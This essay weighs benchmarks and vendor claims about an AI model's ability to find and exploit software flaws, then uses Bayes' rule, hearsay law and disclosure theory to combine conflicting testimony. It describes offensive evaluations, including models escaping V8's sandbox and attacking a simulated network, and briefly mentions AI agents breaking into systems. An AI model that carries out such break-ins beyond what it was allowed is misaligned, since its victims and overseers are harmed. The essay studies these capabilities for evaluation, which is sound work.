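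Mythos Preview's defenders also simplified the evidence. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly points out that Aisle's first study did not show a cheap model finding these flaws when asked only to search a large program. The essay also says that none of Semgrep's models correctly identified either flaw, which is true if only complete answers count, but it leaves out the near misses.

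### Why benchmarks disagree about the lead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. In 2026, Mythos Preview's measured lead over GPT-5.5 varied widely between benchmarks, mainly because they tested different skills.

XBOW sells automated penetration tests that use AI models from several companies. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports XBOW's evaluation of Mythos Preview. XBOW runs old versions of web applications that contain known flaws and lets a model take up to 80 actions against each one. The model passes only if it proves that the flaw can be exploited. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the application's source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

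A relative figure like 42% is hard to interpret without the starting point. Mythos Preview would have missed 29 flaws out of 100 if Opus 4.6 had missed 50, but only about 6 if Opus 4.6 had missed 10. Ziegler also compares the models by their odds of success, meaning hits divided by misses. A model that improves from 90% to 95% more than doubles its odds, from 9 to 19, but finds only five more flaws in every hundred. Both descriptions are accurate, but odds make differences between high success rates look much larger.

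The evaluation also found weaknesses in Mythos Preview. When XBOW asked models whether particular commands were safe to run against a client's website, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 81.2% of the time. Mythos Preview also tended to exaggerate the practical importance of what it found, which agrees with the severity ratings in Anthropic's own bug records. For the same money, XBOW could get better results by letting a cheaper model work for longer.

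Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* calls XBOW independent and quotes its praise of the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision". The quoted article also criticises the model's judgement and cost. XBOW is independent in that Anthropic doesn't own it, but Anthropic gave it early access, and the article ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of XBOW's product. The criticisms can't have been written to please Anthropic, but they do suit XBOW, which benefits when customers need several models and a system to control them.

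In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested a later stage of an attack. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The models received the patch for each flaw, so they did not have to search for the flaws themselves. They had 300 turns to get as far as they could towards controlling the engine, and three attempts at each flaw. An automatic grader checked for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control.

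| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protective sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Took full control | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that stopped at the first stage would have shown no important difference between the three models, and one that stopped at the second would have shown Mythos Preview moderately ahead. At the third stage, Mythos Preview succeeded on more than twice as many flaws as either of the other models, which hardly ever succeeded at the last two stages. Gemini was ahead of GPT-5.5 at the third stage but behind it at the fourth, so even the models' ranking depends on where the test stops.

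Other published scores for the same benchmark differ slightly. Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to take full control with coaching from the test program. Cheng and colleagues give 21 because they count every flaw it exploited either with or without coaching. GPT-5.5 succeeded once with OpenAI's own command-line tool. Cheng and colleagues mention a score of 2 for the only other successful model, presumably GPT-5.5 again, with a proprietary scaffold. A fair comparison needs scores from the same set-up, but the gap remains whichever of these scores is used. From 18 successes in 41, Wilson's method puts Mythos Preview's success rate between about 30% and 59%. One success in 41 would put GPT-5.5's rate below 13%, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

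Anthropic ran the tests of its own models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts for the public models only, so outsiders can check how GPT-5.5 failed but not how Mythos Preview succeeded. Both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties. It isn't clear whether that job would lead him to overstate or understate what AI can do. Lee and another expert had once discussed a plan for exploiting one of the flaws and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. After reading the transcripts, Lee compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. This is much more modest than Mozilla's comparison with the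 world's best.

ExploitBench supports the main result of Anthropic's own Firefox experiment, in which Mythos Preview built far more exploits than Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains that each model had 250 attempts, five at each of 50 known flaws, and that Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley left V8's own protections on. Full control in their test still means roughly control of one browser tab, and it doesn't include the later work of making an exploit reliable on other people's computers.

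*ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark, found a much smaller gap. It contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and Linux. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The main test turned security protections off, gave every model two hours and let each use its developer's recommended tool. ExploitBench limited turns instead of hours and used the same tool for every model in its main comparison. Turning protections off should help a model that can trigger flaws but can't get past the protections, which is where GPT-5.5 usually stopped in ExploitBench. *ExploitGym* also varied the protections to isolate their effect. But the two benchmarks also differ in their limits, tools and choice of flaws, so the protections may explain only part of the difference between their results.

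### Why benchmarks date quickly

A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they solve nearly every task. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why people believed that GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the tests they relied on were close to the maximum, and a gap between the models appeared when harder tests were released.

AISI had the same trouble with its own puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small, self-contained target. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it did about as well as its rivals on the easier ones.

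AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures trends using a set of puzzles, only six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the limit because the models' success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a trend, but it warns that the limit makes the models look weaker than they are.

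Another problem with testing models on older, known flaws is that the models may have learned from researchers' published explanations of them during training. Lee and Brumley designed their grader so that copying an old exploit would not work, but they can't rule out that models remembered something useful. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on financial programs by using only flaws reported after the models' training data ended, which left them with a small sample of 12.

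The table puts the main comparisons side by side.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's six longest puzzles, 2.5 million tokens | Break into a small, self-contained target | Always solved 6 | Always solved 5 |
| AISI's simulated company network | Complete a 32-step attack with no defenders | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| *ExploitGym* | Exploit a known flaw with protections off | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |
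| *ExploitBench* | Exploit a known flaw with V8's protections on | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

Readers could cite the first row as evidence that the two models are about equal, or the last as evidence that Mythos Preview is far ahead. None of the four tests measures how well a model searches a large program for unknown flaws, the subject of Anthropic's most famous claim.

### AISI's attempts on a simulated network

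AISI's cyber range The Last Ones tests many skills together by requiring a model to steal protected data from a simulated company's internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets credit for its progress.

Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version later finished six of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rates are very uncertain. If p is the share of successes and n the number of attempts, Wilson's 95% interval runs between

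(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For three successes in ten, this gives about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it gives about 31% to 83%.

The two ranges overlap a good deal. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time, so the count of completed attacks is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, which the April version had not finished, and this is further evidence of an improvement.

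The claim that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones has the same weakness. Opus 4.6 didn't finish in any of its ten attempts, but the difference between Mythos Preview's three completions and zero could also be luck. Average progress is more informative because it uses every attempt. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

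These intervals account only for chance variation between attempts on this network with this token limit. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. The range had no defenders, so the model might be less successful on a real network. More attempts would narrow the intervals but would not show whether defenders would have detected the attack.

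AISI has less to gain than a vendor from either result. It said it was building defended networks, and its December test on a hardened network was a step toward this.

### Whether decoys stop AI attackers

Defenders often plant decoys, such as fake machines or passwords, to catch intruders. Horizon3's research on these decoys is the main evidence behind Snehal Antani's claim that models do badly on defended networks. The company's whitepaper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models from ten providers with those of 47 red-teamers, who attack organisations' systems to test them. The reported rates of taking decoys are 92% for AI attackers and 37% for human experts.

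If those rates are right, decoys could make very good alarms against AI, but the rates don't show that the attacks would fail. A human attacker who spends an afternoon on a fake weakness may never get to the real one beside it. In Horizon3's study that protection largely disappeared, because the models went after both. The whitepaper concludes that decoys still work against AI, but for different reasons. They would help a company that disconnects an intruder as soon as it touches a decoy, but might not help one that hopes to keep the intruder busy.

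Horizon3 addresses the whitepaper to the security and technology chiefs who might buy its AI attack testing, so it has the same commercial stake here as in Antani's sponsored interview. The study also measured separate decisions under controlled conditions, which are easier to count than complete attacks but don't closely resemble them.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that its main measure went from 19% to 97% when the same models were prompted to take deception into account, with nothing else changed. A finding that AI attackers fall for decoys may therefore apply only to attackers that haven't thought about them. Defenders can also adapt. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (November 2026) is about decoys designed specifically for AI attackers.

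AISI's December result is better evidence about hardened networks, because the models had to complete the whole break-in. It doesn't contradict Horizon3's finding that models take the bait, because with nobody watching the network, a model could make many noisy mistakes and still succeed.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out | Who ran it and what they could gain |
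|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle's first replication | The function that contains the flaw | The search and building an exploit | Aisle, which sells a system that works with many models |
| Semgrep's replication | The file and a simple request | Mythos Preview itself, long searches and exploits | Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software |
| XBOW's benchmark | Old web applications and the number of actions | Unknown flaws and active defenders | XBOW, which sells AI penetration tests and had early access |
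| ExploitBench | Known flaws, their patches, the tool and the number of turns | The search and use against real victims | Academics, one with a job at Bugcrowd; Anthropic ran its own models |
| AISI's The Last Ones | The network, the starting access and the token limit | Defenders, defensive software and any cost to setting off alarms | AISI, which needs companies' cooperation |
| Horizon3's decoy study | The decisions put to models and people | Complete attacks and the defenders' response | Horizon3, which sells attack testing |

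A test of AI hacking deserves more trust if it has these features:

- **A published protocol.** Outsiders can see the prompts, tools, limits and scoring rules, and preferably the result of every run. Semgrep's tables made it possible to correct its own text.
- **A fair baseline.** The older or cheaper model gets the same information, tools and budget as the new one. A comparison that also gives each model its best scaffold is useful, as long as it is reported separately.
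- **A count of false positives.** The testers include safe or repaired code and say how many warnings were wrong. Aisle's first results looked much less impressive after it did this.
- **Several runs.** The report gives successes and attempts, and doesn't treat the best of three as the usual result.
- **No veto by the developer.** The testers can publish bad results without the AI company's permission. XBOW wrote in May that it could "finally" share what it had found, which suggests that Anthropic had a say in the timing. That is a smaller worry than a say in the content, but testers should disclose both.

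## Combining the evidence into a probability

A reader who follows a dispute like the one over Mythos Preview may end up with a company's announcement, a rival's test, a maintainer's verdict and a list of fixed bugs that point in different directions. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a way to work out how far each of them should move her. It is simplest with odds. A claim with a 40% probability has odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. When new evidence arrives,

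new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one converts them back into a probability.

### What a stake does to the ratio

Under Bayes' rule, the weight of testimony depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Someone who would say the same thing either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, however expert she is, because her knowledge has no effect on what she says.

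Few speakers are that extreme, but a small model shows what happens in between. Suppose an expert with no stake would say "yes" to a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Now give her a stake in "yes", and let s be the chance that the stake decides her answer whatever she has found. The likelihood ratio of her "yes" is then

(s + 0.9(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s))

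| Chance that the stake decides (s) | Says yes if true | Says yes if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More expertise helps only up to a point. Even if she never made a mistake, the ratio would be 1/s. If her stake determines her answer half the time, that ratio is 2, so her claim can at most double the odds.

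A larger stake weakens her "yes" as evidence but not her "no", which only becomes rarer. She says "no" only when her stake has not determined her answer, and then with a 10% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The chance that her stake has not determined her answer multiplies both figures, so it cancels out of their ratio, and her "no" is eight times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

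Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments don't help in judging a source's reliability, and that a Bayesian approach can capture important parts of it. The model used here is crude, because a real stake usually influences a judgement rather than overriding it, and because s varies with the claim. It is small for a count of confirmed bugs and much larger for a prediction about crime.

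### Four speakers and a fix record

A reader might start with a 40% probability that a new model is substantially better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and none is an estimate for Mythos Preview.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
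| The developer says yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 51% |
| A tester with early access says yes | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.29 | 71% |
| A rival seller says no | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 57% |
| A maintainer says no | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 36% |

The developer has the same figures as the expert who answers according to their stake half the time. The tester would like to keep her access, but she has less to gain than the developer, and a disappointing result would do her little harm. The rival nearly always denies the claim when it is false, and denies it half the time when it is true. The maintainer sells nothing that competes with the model, but he has seen its results on only one project and is proud of his code.

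After four opinions, the reader's probability is 36%, close to where she began. Reading them in a different order would give the same figure, but if she had stopped after the launch coverage, with opinions from only the developer and an enthusiastic partner, she would have been at 71%.

Now a different project publishes its record of fixed bugs, which includes many serious flaws that the model found. The reader thinks such a record is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her probability rises to about 70%. The record raises it much more than the four speakers did together, because a project would rarely have hundreds of real fixes to show if the claim were false.

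The ratio is only four, despite so many repairs, because the claim is that the model is substantially better than earlier ones, and a project can also fix hundreds of bugs by searching harder or building a better scaffold, as Mozilla did. The ratio would be enormous for the weaker claim that the model finds real flaws at all.

### Which inputs matter

The reader can find out how much depends on each guess by changing one at a time.

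| Change | Without the fix record | With the fix record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 70% |
| Start at 20% | 18% | 46% |
| Start at 60% | 56% | 84% |
| The developer would say yes regardless | 27% | 59% |
| The tester is nearly as likely to say yes if the claim is false (0.70) | 22% | 53% |
| The rival would say no regardless | 51% | 81% |
| The maintainer's project says little about others (0.50 against 0.60) | 53% | 82% |
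| The fix record is only twice as likely if the claim is true | 36% | 53% |
| The fix record is ten times as likely | 36% | 85% |

The tester's reliability affects the estimate more than the developer's motives do, although much of the public argument is about the motives. The developer's likelihood ratio was already close to 1, so discounting it further has a limited effect. Giving the announcement no weight lowers the final probability from 70% to 59%, while seriously doubting the tester lowers it to 53%. A reader with limited time would therefore do better to find out how the tester worked, and whether an older model would have found the same bugs, than to read more about the developer's finances.

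The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. A figure of 40 per cent, for example, might come from how often earlier announcements of this kind held up. If that figure already reflects the evidence the reader is about to add, that evidence will be counted twice.

### Five commentators and one paper

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each speaker adds new evidence. Suppose a study appears that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A reader who gave the claim a 40% probability should lower it to 25%. If five commentators then cite the study and she counts the study and each citation as separate studies, she ends up at 1%.

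Goldman gave a proof that such followers can be worth nothing. Call the claim H and the two experts X and Y. When both assert H, their combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, and H) / P(Y says H | X says H, and not H)]

The vertical bar means "given that". If Y blindly follows X, he agrees whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1 and doesn't affect the result. The same is true if he repeats X 40% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because the fraction is then 0.4 divided by 0.4. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false. That could be the case if he ran his own experiment, or checked X's reasons for mistakes and found none.

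Chase Brower read Aisle's April paper in this second way when he found the false alarm on repaired code, which a commentator who only repeated the headline could not have caught. Because Brower could have caught an error, his agreement would have been some evidence for the paper if he had found none.

Coady (2006) replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt explain Coady's weather forecast example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Sensible people who repeat whatever a certain meteorologist says may know little about the weather but be good at telling which meteorologists to believe. If so, their trust in her is some evidence that she is right.

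Suppose a reader thinks X is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or one who is right only 50% of the time. X's assertion of H alone then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Y can't judge the claim himself, but he repeats reliable experts 80% of the time and useless ones only 20% of the time. If Y agrees with X, the ratio rises to 0.41 to 0.09, or about 4.6. Coady is right that a mere follower can add support, but this follower also meets Goldman's condition because, given what the reader knows, he is more likely to agree with X when H is true.

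Followers of this kind can at most convince the reader that X is reliable. If she were sure of that, X's word would have a ratio of 9, and even a thousand followers could not raise it further. A second reliable expert who investigated separately would bring the combined ratio to 81. A respected cryptographer who cites Aisle's paper therefore adds a little evidence, since he presumably wouldn't cite a firm he thought incompetent, and people who pass on his post add almost none.

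In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett offers a test that doesn't require knowing who copied whom. If a reader could have predicted with certainty that two experts would agree, their shared opinion counts only as much as one expert's. He imagines a woman, Dawn, who tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, while millions of other people go by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is male is still about 50%, because the millions were bound to agree with each other once the first had spoken, even though none of them copied anyone.

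Security testers who have never met can still make the same mistake. If ten of them show small models only the function that contains a flaw, all ten may report success, but none will have tested whether the models can find that function themselves. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a hypothesis in error. Agreement about a model between a maintainer, a benchmark designer and an incident responder is therefore more convincing than agreement between three benchmark designers, because each would notice different mistakes.

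Agreement between witnesses is also stronger evidence when they agree on a specific detail than when they agree on a general claim. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that a witness loses no credibility by reporting something that was improbable only because it is so specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery. A witness who does lose credibility by saying something improbable can regain it when an independent witness agrees. Two teams that haven't spoken to each other are unlikely to report the same missing check in the same function by coincidence, but if they agree only that a model is a major advance, they may have been influenced by the same general enthusiasm.

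### Admissions that cost the speaker something

American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the court and offered as proof of what it asserts. One exception covers a statement against the speaker's own interest when the speaker can't testify. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires the statement to be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. A report from the New Jersey Courts traces this to the assumption that people don't make statements that harm themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. The same assumption made the expert's "no" strong evidence in the small model above.

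A Supreme Court drugs case shows where the assumption fails. In FindLaw's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris in a rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris admitted he was carrying it, said it belonged to a man named Williamson, and described a plan to leave it in a dumpster. When an agent prepared to watch the delivery, Harris admitted he had made up the dumpster plan. The trial court had let the agent repeat all of this to the jury, and the Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice O'Connor wrote that the self-incriminating parts of a confession do not make the other parts more credible, because one of the best ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth. Judges therefore have to examine each remark separately.

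Justice Ginsburg would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had already found the cocaine, so admitting to it did him little harm, and blaming Williamson might get him a shorter sentence.

When a laboratory discloses a break-in by its own agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, a reader following O'Connor would take the disclosure apart:

- That the break-in happened is against the laboratory's interest, since it invites lawsuits and regulation. The victim can also check it. A reader can be nearly certain that it is true.
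- That the agent was remarkably skilful is different, because it advertises the product. It deserves no extra credit for appearing beside an admission.
- That the laboratory noticed quickly and has fixed the cause is an excuse, and even a laboratory that had done neither would want to say so.

Ginsburg's point also applies here. If the victim has already noticed the intruder, the laboratory may be admitting only what was about to become public.

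Even a small chance that an expert benefits from an admission can make it much weaker evidence. In the model, the expert's "no" was eight times likelier if the claim was false. If we keep the 50% chance that her stake makes her say yes, but add a 10% chance that a hidden advantage makes her say no whatever the truth, the ratio falls from eight to three (0.42 against 0.14). A laboratory that loses reputation and gains publicity from the same disclosure may well be in this position, and outsiders can't tell which effect its managers expected to be larger.

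Even a fully believable break-in is only modest evidence for the claim in the worked example, because an older model with the same tools and time might have got in too. If the reader thinks a new model would have succeeded 60% of the time and an old one 40%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. In criminal cases, the amended hearsay rule requires judges to weigh the circumstances in which a person made an admission and any other evidence that supports or undermines it. It is sensible to treat a reported break-in the same way, by checking it against the victim's logs.

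### What silence shows

Whether a reader should count missing information against a company depends on how burdensome it would have been to disclose. One example is the count of unfiltered false alarms, whose absence Schneier and David Lie complained about.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that a seller's silence can be evidence of poor quality. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, and each seller knows its own and can easily prove it. The sellers with a 5 will disclose it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so the sellers with a 4 disclose too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and then the 2s, until only the sellers with a 1 stay silent and buyers correctly infer their quality. Economists call this unravelling.

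*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. This benefited them because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Play came to match the theory only in a version where everyone learned the hidden number after each round and players switched roles. Readers of security news seldom get such prompt corrections, so they probably trust silence too much when the silent party could easily have spoken.

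However, the conditions this argument depends on often don't hold in AI hacking. A seller may have nothing to reveal. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or learned nothing. Similarly, an organisation with early access that has published no verdict may have found the model useless, or may not have tested it properly. Speakers may also be unsure what their audience wants to hear, which is the problem in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). A high hacking score may please a laboratory's investors but alarm its regulators, which gives the laboratory a reason not to publish a score.

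Confidentiality contracts are the clearest case where the conditions fail. Suppose a company that is free to speak would publish a good figure 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 0.8, or a quarter, for the claim that the figure is good. Now suppose a contract keeps testers quiet 95% of the time when the result is good and 97% when it is bad. The ratio is then 0.98, so close to 1 that their silence is almost no evidence either way. XBOW apparently had to wait until May to publish its findings on Mythos Preview, so its silence in April was probably no evidence of what it had found.

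In April, Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws and didn't publish a false-alarm rate. Withholding the details was not evidence either way, since any responsible company would have done the same. But publishing a false-alarm rate would not have helped attackers, so leaving it out was some evidence that the rate was poor or that nobody had measured it carefully. In May, Anthropic reported on a large batch of findings, and reviewers judged about nine in ten to be real. The batch may have been filtered before review, so this doesn't fully answer the complaint about the missing rate, but a reader who had assumed the worst in April would have gone too far.

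The same reasoning applies to selective reporting. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A buyer should wonder which charts the salesman chose not to show. If an AI company reports three hacking benchmarks out of the ten that its rivals use, the missing seven are also evidence, at least if the company could have run them cheaply.

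### Whether invented numbers are worth anything

Nobody has measured how often rival sellers deny true claims about AI models, so a critic can fairly call 0.50 and 0.90 made up. Putting them into a formula may only make a guess look more rigorous than it is.

Lawyers have the same argument about evidence in court, where Bozza, Taroni and Aitken defend the use of subjective starting probabilities. They treat a probability as a coherent statement of what someone knows, which doesn't require a table of frequencies. They would have forensic experts supply the likelihood ratio and the court supply the starting odds, and then vary the odds to see whether the conclusion holds. They think this lets others inspect the subjective part. A reader can do the same by choosing her own starting odds and asking someone who knows the field how surprising a fix record would be if the model were nothing special.

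The defence is partly right. Someone who writes "the maintainer's doubts outweigh the company's boasts" has also guessed at ratios but hasn't shown them, so nobody can tell which guess is wrong. But varying the inputs won't correct a guess that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, or add a consideration the reader never thought of.

Some likelihood ratios can be based on data. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit papers were always right, the company-funded papers avoided an unfavourable conclusion for about 87% of the drugs that deserved one (1 − 5/38). The lack of an unfavourable conclusion in a company-funded paper would then have a ratio of only 1/0.87, or about 1.15. Companies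 may have funded better drugs, so this calculation probably makes their papers look more biased than they were. Cancer drugs are also very different from software. Still, the figure gives some idea of how low the ratio for a sponsored endorsement could be.

The result is best reported as a range. If the reader's starting point could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the ratio for the fix record anywhere from 2 to 10, the worked example ends between 30% and 93%. That range is wide, and reporting 70% without it would be misleading. She still learns from the exercise that the fix record deserves her attention first. For a claim about harm, she might have no idea whether an attack report is twice or fifty times as likely if AI made the difference. In that case, she may do better to skip the calculation and say that she doesn't know.

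### Discounting twice, and discounting only opponents

The developer's ratio of 1.58 already allows for its stake, since a disinterested expert's "yes" had a ratio of 4.5. If a reader halves 1.58 because the company sells the model, she gets 0.79, and her result before the fix record falls from 36% to 22%. A ratio below 1 treats the developer's praise as evidence against the model, which would make sense only if companies praised bad models more often than good ones. She would make the same mistake less visibly if she started at 20% instead of 40% because "companies always exaggerate" and then discounted the announcement for exaggeration too. If outside maintainers have confirmed a bug, it is also a mistake to discount it because an AI company reported it, since their check has already dealt with the company's stake.

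People also tend to look for stakes mainly among those who disagree with them. *From Independence to Conciliationism* describes a blatantly question-begging way to dismiss disagreement, in which I reason that I am right, so the other person must be wrong, and her view gives me no reason to doubt mine. Pointing to stakes can be a less blatant way of doing the same thing, if I treat only the people who disagree with me as biased.

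People who discount for self-interest only when they doubt a claim can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a believer in the new model and a sceptic both start at 40% and hear the same four people. The believer treats the developer as a disinterested expert, with a ratio of 4.5, keeps the tester's earlier ratio, and dismisses the rival and the maintainer as self-interested, with ratios of 1. This takes him to 87%. The sceptic dismisses the developer and the tester, treats the rival as disinterested, with a ratio of one eighth, and keeps the maintainer's earlier ratio. This takes her to 3%. Adding the fix record, which is good evidence, still leaves them far apart, at 96% and 12%.

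A reader can guard against this by writing down each speaker's two probabilities based only on his position, before looking up what he said. If she already knows what the speakers said, she can imagine that a rival seller had praised the model and the developer had called it a disappointment, and ask whether she would still describe their stakes the same way.
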